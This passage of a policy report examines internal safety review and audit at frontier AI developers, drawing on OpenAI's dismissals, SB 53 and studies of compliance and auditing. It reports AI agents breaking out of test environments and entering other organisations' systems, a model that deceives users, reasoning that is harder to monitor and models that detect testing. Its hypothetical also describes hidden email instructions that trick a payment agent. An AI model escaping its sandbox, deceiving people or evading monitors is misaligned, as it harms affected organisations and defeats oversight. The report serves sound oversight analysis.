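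OpenAI disputes that it neglects such concerns. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising problems, and acts promptly when outside researchers report a flaw. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said that it had slowed some of its development. His reply is included in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026) of the newspaper's article. According to employees cited in the summary, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

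The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee deal with formal decisions about models and safeguards. So an emailed complaint about how a test is running, or an alarm that on-call staff have closed, may never reach either of them.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced internal concerns about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

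After the attack, OpenAI's oversight bodies became much more active. OpenAI told reporters that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company also brought in METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisation Redwood Research to check its findings and publish their own assessments. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told it to preserve internal documents. The May observations and the June decision are now potential evidence, which gives every developer a reason both to take the next alarm seriously and to put less in writing.

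### What Anthropic and Meta found

Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own testing incidents within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not break out of their test environment; someone had accidentally given them internet access, which they should not have had at that stage.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing these cases, which is more than many companies would do. But it disclosed them after models had entered other organisations' systems, so the controls had already failed. The timing also suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted other developers to look harder at their own tests, or at least to talk about what they had found. An internal auditor might have asked earlier whether the test computers were really cut off from the internet.

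Reported incidents are not a fair test of the Index's governance grades, because a company that looks more carefully will find more of them. Anthropic had the best governance grade, and its models still got into systems without permission. A developer that reports no incidents may have safer tests, worse monitoring or a more cautious legal department.

### A skewed set of cases

Nobody has a complete list of internal reviews at frontier companies, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. The cases that become public are extreme, such as when a company publicizes its decision to hold back a model or a journalist obtains an email about a warning that proved right. Reviews that led to a small fix, and warnings that executives ignored without harm, rarely make the news.

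Most of the details also come from people with something to gain. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure, though it let outsiders check that account. Anthropic decides what to tell the public about Mythos. The employees who spoke to the New York Times had lost an argument with their managers, and former employees may want to justify themselves.

We also have no comparison group. All the leading developers test their models, so we can't see what a similar company without reviewers would have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. It might have released the model, or it might have realized that a product that deceives its users would be hard to sell. A comparison over time is no easier, because the models became much more capable during 2026 while governments, customers and rivals changed how they reacted to risk.

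We can't estimate from these cases how often internal review prevents harm. It sometimes changes what companies do, since its findings have stopped a major release. But the public can't assume that a company will act on a serious warning sign just because its own staff have noticed it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

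The three addressed their reply to the company's main oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press and give a separate explanation for each of them:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak said publicly that the company objected to the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter maintains that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation as it went along.
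- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter describes how Wang asked for the access to end, found that the IT department had not removed it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

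Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to protect its secrets, and internal auditors must also follow rules about confidential material. An employee can break those rules in good faith while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct.

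For internal review, the dismissals' effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. The three dismissed employees write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They offer no survey or other measure of this, and they are not the best judges of how people still at the company feel. But the worry is reasonable, because staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired are safest saying less, both to outside evaluators and in writing to managers. Some of Boeing's delegated engineers had a similar fear, even though Boeing had not publicly dismissed three of them.

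The case also shows a gap in legal protection. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, to their managers or to colleagues with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, even if the company has hired them to find out what went wrong.

The researchers also warned in their letter that the reasoning of frontier models is becoming harder to monitor, which could weaken internal review whatever happens to the reviewers. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and reviewers read it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Korbak had been investigating why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in OpenAI's Astra models. Reviewers who could learn less from the reasoning would have to judge a model more by its behaviour, which is unreliable if the model can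 tell it is being tested.

Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI staff had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to the letter. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person in a meeting who wants to stop a test.

### Alleged breaches of the companies' own rules

Outsiders have accused several companies of breaking the commitments in their safety frameworks. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

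OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed this one could not. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had obeyed the law. The dispute shows how much discretion a developer has when it writes the rule, interprets it and gathers the evidence. An independent internal auditor could at least have pointed out the ambiguity before the release, when the company had time to clarify the rule.

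Google faced a similar complaint in 2025, after it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public weeks before publishing a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google DeepMind of breaking a pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said that it was meeting its public commitments. It had described the first release as experimental and had planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. Whether a company has kept a promise about releases can therefore depend partly on how it labels them.

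Companies can also change a promise before they would have to break it. Reviewers for the Index complained of a "moving goalpost" after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their promises to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if the more careful developers paused alone, the less careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but the change removes one of the few points at which an internal finding would automatically have had a large effect. It also leaves a future auditor with fewer and weaker promises to check.

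### The first year of SB 53

By early December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Its most visible result is the companies' written safety frameworks. All five companies had published one by the summer, and several had made theirs more detailed. The approaching deadlines probably helped, although most of the companies had frameworks before the law passed.

It is much harder to find out whether developers follow their own review procedures. They send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office, which does not publish them. The state's first yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 2027, and they will combine and anonymise the information. Readers will therefore learn how many incidents developers reported, but perhaps not which companies had them or whether those companies' reviewers had foreseen them.

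The Hugging Face attack may not count as an incident that a developer must report under SB 53. The statute's definition generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Agents that break into another company and copy its code could fall outside the definition, depending on how the state interprets deception. Ziosi argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity to assess what developers tell it. Until it does, the public will learn about most failures of internal review only when a company admits them, a victim notices or an employee talks to a journalist.

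## When does internal review become box-ticking?

Internal review becomes box-ticking when a company benefits from holding a review regardless of what it finds, and nobody with power over the release has to act on the findings or explain why not. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Sociologists and legal scholars have described the same pattern in schools, hospitals, personnel departments and privacy offices. Their explanations suggest what to look for at an AI developer, where outsiders usually see only the finished documents.

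### Reviews that exist because people expect them

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Having the expected departments makes a company look responsible and lets it defend itself against a charge of negligence, while a company that lacks them looks careless even if it does its job well.

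Following the expected procedures closely can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the official structure in place while staff work in whatever way seems practical. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Inspections could expose the gap, so these organisations keep them few and ceremonial, and people inside and outside overlook oddities and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan don't consider this fraudulent. Trust may even be the best way to get good work out of people when the official rules don't suit the job.

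Decoupling is easier when outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a faulty graduate. An AI developer is partly in both positions, because a customer soon learns whether a model writes working software but can't tell whether the developer properly tested if it could help someone make biological weapons. If the theory is right, we would expect reviews of rare catastrophic risks to be more ceremonial than reviews of everyday faults, and companies to have similar safety frameworks and committees but quite different practices. Meyer and Rowan offered their ideas as propositions for others to test, so the theory is a reason to check whether a company's review is ceremonial but doesn't show that it is.

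Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that because results are often hard to measure, auditors check whether an organisation has procedures that ought to produce good results. At an AI developer, they might confirm that the company has a testing policy, that staff followed it and that the right executive signed the form, without finding out whether the model is dangerous.

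Internal audit in the strict sense is especially open to this criticism, because its job is to check controls. But auditors can't wait for results when they fear a catastrophe. They can still test whether a procedure works, for example by planting a known fault in a trial system and seeing whether the review catches it.

### How a company's paperwork can become the legal standard

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act's ban on workplace discrimination. Edelman concluded that the employers' own compliance structures gradually came to define what the law required, a process called legal endogeneity. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains how it works:

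1. The law sets a broad goal but leaves its practical meaning unclear.
2. Lawyers and compliance staff interpret it mainly as a risk to the company, such as the risk of a lawsuit.
3. They create policies, training courses and offices to reduce that risk.
4. The people who run these structures bring in business goals. Employers began to talk less about race and sex discrimination and more about diversity in general, which could include differences in dress or communication style.
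5. Employees and others come to see the structures as compliance, so fewer people challenge the employer.
6. Judges first mention the structures, then treat them as relevant evidence, and finally accept their existence as proof that the employer obeyed the law.

California's SB 53 could start the same process, because it requires developers to describe their "internal governance practices" without specifying what those practices must achieve. If most developers set up a review committee, a court might one day ask only whether a developer had one, even if the committee had no power to delay a dangerous model.

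Waldman found signs of this process in privacy compliance. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees felt that the privacy team didn't really want to get in the way of new designs. Of 13 compliance professionals, 11 agreed with an executive who said the company documented everything to have a log if someone came after it. Lawyers told Waldman that European law defines risk as risk to the individual, but that company programmes often deal with the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. An AI developer's review could similarly shift from assessing whether a model might hurt people to assessing the risk of lawsuits.

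These interviews show that box-ticking happens in large technology companies, but they are too few to show how common it is. Waldman also accepts that many privacy structures restrain companies.

An outside assessor doesn't necessarily prevent box-ticking. In a 2011 settlement with Google, the Federal Trade Commission required an independent assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years. The first assessment concluded that Google's controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. According to Waldman, the only evidence it cited was Google's own statements. However, Waldman read a redacted version, so the assessor may have done tests that the public couldn't see.

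Evidence for the last step, in which the authorities accept the structure as proof, is weaker in privacy. In one of Waldman's examples, a complaint from 2000, the FTC mentioned that the online shop Toysmart had joined a scheme that certified websites' privacy policies. But the complaint was against Toysmart, so the certificate hadn't protected it. In 2014 the FTC also took action against the scheme's operator, TRUSTe, for failing to do the annual rechecks it had promised. Waldman concedes that it was too early to tell how far the process would go in privacy law. The British court that rejected South Wales Police's data protection assessment in 2020 also examined its contents, not just whether the police had done one.

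Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. A law requiring impact assessments would aim to make developers consider harms early enough to prevent them, and to produce records that help the public and later lawmakers. Because developers have the expertise and the information, they would inevitably have discretion over how to do the assessment. Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to influence how they use that discretion, so the first goal would be met only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance".

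Selbst is more optimistic about the second goal, because regulators could learn a lot even if only some companies complied properly. That seems right for technical choices, such as which data a company used, but it is less convincing for dangerous findings, because the same fear of liability gives companies a reason to describe them vaguely or leave them out.

### Signs that a review can't change much

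These theories point to seven causes of box-ticking that an investigator with access to a company's records could look for.

| Cause | Why it weakens the review | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The review follows the decision | Changing course has become too expensive | A launch date announced or a contract signed before the review began |
| The team under review chooses the scope | It can leave out the weakest part of its system | Who wrote the test plan, and which features are missing from it |
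| The standard is vague | Almost any result can pass | Words such as "adequate" with no threshold set beforehand |
| The deadline is too short | Reviewers can't investigate a surprise or repeat a test | Days requested and days allowed; cancelled tests |
| The reviewers depend on the people they review | Bad news could harm their careers | Who sets their pay and who can reassign them |
| Nobody has to answer the findings | Managers can ignore a problem without admitting it | Findings with no owner, reply or closing date |
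| The measure can improve while the risk stays the same | Staff work on the measure | Counts of completed forms or training hours, but no retest of the fault |

Several of these causes have appeared in practice. Boeing's delegated engineers depended on Boeing for their pay, employers in New York City decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring tools, and OpenAI executives cited the launch schedule when employees asked for better monitoring of tests.

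No single sign proves that a review is box-ticking. For example, every product has a deadline, and a company may be willing to miss it, as OpenAI was with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a review with most of the seven signs would have no effect unless the reviewer were unusually brave.

Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions on review forms because they encourage box-ticking. They suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, and linking the questions to past failures. If the form asks "Did you test for misuse?", a team that spent an afternoon on it can answer "yes". It is harder to answer "Which kinds of misuse did you test, how many times, and what happened?" without doing the work, though a practised writer could still fill a page with vague text.

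A form can also contain good questions about the wrong problem. In the 2019 satirical paper *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin imagined an algorithm that chose which elderly people to turn into food. They then made it fair, accountable and transparent by the standards researchers were using at the time. A team could likewise improve a model's score on every listed safety test when the main danger was not on the list.

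### Two companies with the same form

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built an AI agent that reads customers' emails and pays their bills. The main danger is that a criminal could hide instructions in an email and trick the agent into sending money. Both plan to launch on 1 March and must complete the same pre-release form. It asks whether the company tested for hidden instructions, whether it found weaknesses, whether it addressed them and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both answer "yes" to all four questions.

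Alder starts its review eight weeks before the launch. The reviewer chooses the tests and can hold up the release. Hidden instructions trick the agent into paying a false bill in 14 of 200 attempts (7%). The engineers change the agent so that it can pay only people the customer has already approved. When the reviewer repeats the test, one attempt succeeds. The reviewer also wants a 24-hour wait before every payment, but the head of product refuses. The written reasons are that customers sometimes need to pay urgent bills and that the new limit already stops nearly all the attacks.

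Birch starts its review four days before the launch, after advertising the date. The product team picks 20 test emails, and one of them tricks the agent. The team records a minor weakness, writes "monitoring in place" and counts the problem as addressed, although nobody has been assigned to do the monitoring. Birch could also have missed the weakness. If its agent was as easy to trick as Alder's, a test with 20 emails had about a 23% chance of finding nothing (0.93 multiplied by itself 20 times). With 200 emails, that chance would have been close to zero.

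A regulator who read only the forms would have no reason to treat the companies differently. Their other records would tell them apart:

| Record | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Design history | Payment limit added nine days after the finding | No change after the review began |
| Release schedule | Launch moved from 1 March to 22 March, with the finding given as the reason | 1 March throughout |
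| Replies to findings | One accepted; one refused by a named executive, with reasons | No reply from any manager |
| Retest | 200 attempts, one success | None |
| Check three months later | The limit was off for business customers, and engineers switched it on | The same sentence about monitoring, copied into the form for the next version |

The refused recommendation is some evidence that Alder's review is more than box-ticking. If managers accept everything a reviewer suggests, the reviewer may have learned to suggest only what they will accept. A written refusal also makes a named person accountable for the decision if a criminal later exploits the gap.

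Like refusal rates in environmental assessment, these records are harder to interpret if the review starts to deter bad designs. After a year, Alder's engineers might build payment limits into every new agent because they know the reviewer will ask for them. Later reviews would find little, and Alder would launch on time with few changes, much like Birch. A reader could distinguish the two companies only by using documents from before the reviews, such as early designs and engineers' questions to the reviewer.

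Companies could also produce the right records without making anything safer. A manager could add three spare weeks to a schedule and then announce a three-week delay for safety. If a regulator rewarded companies for changing their designs, reviewers might ask for trivial changes. Records are most convincing when they are consistent. At Alder, the test result explains the design change, the change explains the delay, and the retest shows that the change worked.

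### Privacy officers who had real influence

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan found compliance staff doing more than paperwork. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field, and found a growing emphasis on preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations, in addition to the usual notices and consent forms. They found this even though they largely agreed with critics that American privacy law, as written, was weak, incomplete and confusing. For example, a privacy officer concerned only with form might add a new use of location data to the privacy policy. One concerned with expectations might also ask whether it would shock customers, and argue for dropping the feature.

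Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to several outside pressures. The FTC had begun to act as a privacy regulator, privacy advocates had become more influential, and companies faced market and media pressure to protect privacy. Privacy officers had also become a profession, with colleagues at other companies to learn from.

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compares corporate privacy practices in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. It found the strongest practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to have compliance processes that were less a part of everyday work. This fits poorly with Edelman's theory that ambiguity allows companies to empty a law of its meaning.

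The studies relied heavily on what people said about their own companies, and privacy officers chosen as leaders are probably better than average. Waldman describes the research as covering nine leading privacy professionals, but the full project was larger. In IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, Mulligan speaks of scores of interviews across the five countries. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a privacy scholar, they had interviewed engineers and others at the same firms, as well as regulators. The research is good evidence that a privacy office can have real influence, but it can't show how many do.

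In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari disputed Waldman's conclusions, calling it "a false conclusion" that assessments weren't working.

Even an office that a company sets up for appearances can become powerful. Waldman notes that emphasising the danger of fines gets privacy staff into senior meetings, where they can influence policy. Edelman accepted that compliance staff who are committed to a law's purpose can make a symbolic structure more effective. Some of the Army Corps of Engineers' environmental specialists gained influence in this way. This may happen because, according to Meyer and Rowan, people who take part in an organisation's ceremonies also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

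An AI company might hire a head of safety review mainly to reassure the public. If that person is good at the job, engineers may start asking for advice before they build anything. Dismissing or ignoring the reviewer would then be embarrassing, because the company has told the public how important the job is.

### How both accounts could be true

Part of the disagreement may come from whom the researchers interviewed. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2017) builds on Bamberger and Mulligan's work but argues that privacy officers at the top of a company can't make privacy part of its routine by themselves. Engineers make many of the design decisions, and Waldman found that they often had little connection to the privacy staff. The same company could therefore have a sincere privacy officer and an engineering team that treats privacy as a form to complete. An investigator who interviewed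 only the head of safety at an AI developer might never learn whether its engineers treated safety review the same way.

The effect of a vague law probably also depends on who can challenge the company's interpretation. If a regulator is active and journalists and advocates are watching, a company can't be sure that any checklist will satisfy them, so it has a reason to think about the harm. If nobody is watching, the company's interpretation is likely to go unchallenged. This would fit the American privacy officers' accounts and Short and Toffel's finding that factories were more likely to police themselves as promised when regulators inspected them closely.

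More precise rules help prevent box-ticking only if they specify outcomes rather than procedures. Waldman found that clear privacy rules often concern procedures, which companies can satisfy with documents. Requiring a 40-page risk assessment for every model would likewise be clear, but it would mostly produce paperwork. Companies would have less room to substitute paperwork for compliance if a rule prohibited agents from making payments their users haven't authorised, but lawmakers can write such rules only for dangers they already understand.

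Reviewers have more influence when the harm they warn about would drive customers away. A privacy officer can argue that people will leave a service that misuses their data, but a reviewer worried that a model could help someone build biological weapons has a weaker commercial argument. Outside pressure therefore matters more for such risks, but it is hardest to apply to models that a company uses only internally.

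## Which features make an internal audit requirement effective?

An internal audit requirement is most likely to change what a developer builds if the auditors review the work before the company has committed to it, see enough to judge it, and report to someone who has to respond. Nobody has tested these features at an AI developer, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning and on evidence from other industries. The best evidence, from a randomised experiment with Indian factories, concerns outside checks on the auditors.

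### Timing

As with dams, acting on a finding costs least before the company has spent money or made promises. Staged reviews like Brazil's, held before a large training run, before wide internal use and before release, would each give the company findings while it can still change its plans.

The earliest review takes place before the model exists, but it can examine the plans, such as which dangerous abilities would make the company stop the training run, who will watch for them, and whether the test computers are really cut off from the internet. The review before internal use can test the model itself before staff depend on it. This review would also cover models that a company never releases, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

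Developers change models constantly, and Gomez and colleagues warn that auditing the model itself may be infeasible when versions follow each other quickly before release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that certain events, such as a training run, a release or a serious incident, should trigger a review. Lawmakers would also have to specify how large a change to an existing model requires a new review, and experts haven't agreed on that.

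### What to examine, and how often

Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels:

| Level | A question the auditors might ask | How soon the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safeguards block requests for help with a weapon? | Soonest | High; may hold up a release | Whether a thief could copy the model |
| System | Would staff notice an attack and contain it? | Later | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
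| Governance | Who can approve a release, and who can overrule them? | Latest | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

Findings about a model go out of date fastest because the model and the methods people use to attack it both keep changing. Suppose auditors find in March that a model's safeguards block 98% of requests for help with a weapon. In April someone discovers a new way of wording the requests, and the figure falls to 70% although the company has changed nothing. In May engineers connect the model to a web browser, and nobody knows the figure any more. By contrast, a finding that the chief executive can overrule the safety panel without telling the board remains true until someone changes the rule.

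Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss serious failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that was hacked in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-response procedures, but it had not fixed known flaws in its software, which the hackers exploited. An auditor who read only the policies might have given Equifax a good report.

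Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing governance and stable systems once a year, and the riskiest models and controls more often, especially after an incident. For unexpected problems, they recommend rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give a less complete answer. Software could continuously check some controls, such as limits on who can access an unreleased model, but someone would then have to audit the software. Frequent audits also take time away from safety work, because the engineers who answer the auditors' questions are often the people who run the safeguards.

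An audit plan can become outdated. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. Auditors following a plan from that summer could have spent the autumn on a less serious risk.

### Who audits, and who hears about it

Auditors who are employees know how the company works and can see sensitive material without taking it outside. But outsiders may dismiss their reports because the company is auditing itself, and an engineer who moves from the safety team to the audit team shouldn't audit controls they recently designed. A hired firm has auditing experience and seems more independent, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services.

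Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then used a mix of in-house and outsourced work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Whoever does the audit should report to the board or an independent board committee, which should control the chief auditor's appointment and pay. Otherwise the executive in charge of a failing project can decide what the directors learn. Boeing's delegated engineers had no separate route to the board, though a better reporting line might not have prevented the crashes. Directors also need to understand the findings, so a board without technical expertise may need its own adviser to assess whether a test was sound.

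### What the auditors can see

Gomez and colleagues sort information into four kinds according to what an auditor could conclude from it. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to make decisions, and written procedures show how controls are supposed to work. Interviews and incident records can reveal whether people use those controls. To judge the model, auditors also need technical material such as test results, system logs and sometimes the model's weights.

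Partial access can still be useful. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights, to make it dangerous. Working from documents alone, METR could recommend improvements but couldn't confirm the results. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had limited access to the private reasoning of two other OpenAI models for a fixed period.

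Companies can also obstruct an auditor by handing over too many documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. A log of the alarm at OpenAI in June 2026 would show when it sounded, but an auditor would have to ask the staff on call why they let the test continue.

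A company should gain nothing by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst if a company withholds information without a good reason. Gomez and colleagues say auditors should at least state that they can give only limited assurance.

### Making findings count

Internal auditors can't block a release, so someone else must have that power. A law could give it to the pre-release reviewer and let only the chief executive lift a hold, in writing and with a copy to the board. The internal auditors could then check whether everyone followed the procedure. A reviewer whose manager runs the product may be afraid to use this power, so the law would also have to protect the reviewer's job and pay.

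The power to stop work should also cover tests. At OpenAI, a rule might have required staff to pause any agent that reached the internet without permission and to tell someone outside the testing team the same day. The company would have to choose such triggers in advance, because people with a deadline can often find an innocent explanation for unusual behavior. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and engineers would resent them.

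Managers should also have to respond to each serious finding, either by fixing the problem and having someone retest it or by stating in writing that they won't fix it. This requirement costs companies little. The auditors should decide which findings are serious, because companies may underrate the severity of their own problems, as American companies did with weaknesses in their financial controls.

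The best support for requiring executives to answer audit recommendations comes from environmental assessment, where Stava and colleagues found that American agencies often changed their decisions after public comments. But anyone could read those comments, and an executive may find it easier to refuse a recommendation that only the board will see.

### Disclosure and honesty

For external audits, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. Internal audit reports could be disclosed in the same way.

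For catastrophic risks, the regulator is probably a more important reader of audit reports than the public. Publicity worked on Mexican petrol stations partly because cheated drivers could buy elsewhere. Most people who might die in an attack planned with a chatbot's help are not its customers, so they can't respond by switching to a competitor. Public summaries still help journalists and researchers notice when a company's account changes.

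Penalties for false statements work better if the law requires specific statements. A report that gives the number of tests, the days allowed for them and the findings that managers rejected is much easier to check than a claim like "We tested the model extensively", which is hard to prove false. Even when statements are specific, a penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

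Employees are often the people who could reveal problems, and auditors depend on what they say. The law should therefore protect employees who report to internal auditors or outside evaluators. California's SB 53 doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers. Payment might reveal problems that no document records, but it could also tempt employees to hold back a complaint instead of raising it early.

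### What happened when someone checked the auditors

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The auditors were outsiders, but each factory chose and paid its own.

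The audit system already required factories to change auditors after three years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the others:

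1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it couldn't look for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

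The auditors became much more honest:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit when engineers re-checked | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

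About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it was concentrated among the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

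The regulator's penalties help explain which factories cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was only slightly above it. Factories seem to have cleaned up where an honest report would have brought the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

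The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

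The result should be applied to internal audit with some care, because an employee probably has even more reason to please the company than an outsider it hires, and a government can't assign a company's employees at random. Random re-checks could work for both internal and external audits. They would be harder to interpret in AI, because two teams testing the same model may not get results as similar as two engineers measuring the same chimney should.

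AI developers are starting to hire outside auditors on much the same terms as Gujarat's factories did. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, argues that the White House accord needs rules because careful auditors will otherwise lose work to careless ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but Gujarat's cheap audits suggest the worry is justified.

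### How an outsider could test the internal auditors

Internal audit can work without outside checking when managers want to know about a problem. If they would rather not know, the records of Boeing and of American company accounts give little reason to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence people can place in an external audit:

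| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews; some view of the model's internal workings | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
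| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and expected neither to be ready before 2027.

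AAL-2 would let an outsider test the internal auditors' work. The outsider would get a list of the company's evaluations, repeat a sample of them, and compare the results. They would use records and interviews to check whether managers followed the release procedure, and would confirm that customers were using the model the company had tested.

When an outsider checks the internal auditors' work by repeating a sample of tests, the outsider has to choose the sample. Suppose the internal auditors accepted 200 test results and 10 of them were wrong. If the outsider repeats 40 at random, there is about a 90% chance of including at least one wrong result, but if the company picks the 40, the chance could be zero. Random sampling also has limits. If only one of the 200 results were wrong, a sample of 40 would include it only 20% of the time, and no sample can reveal a test that the company left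 off the list.

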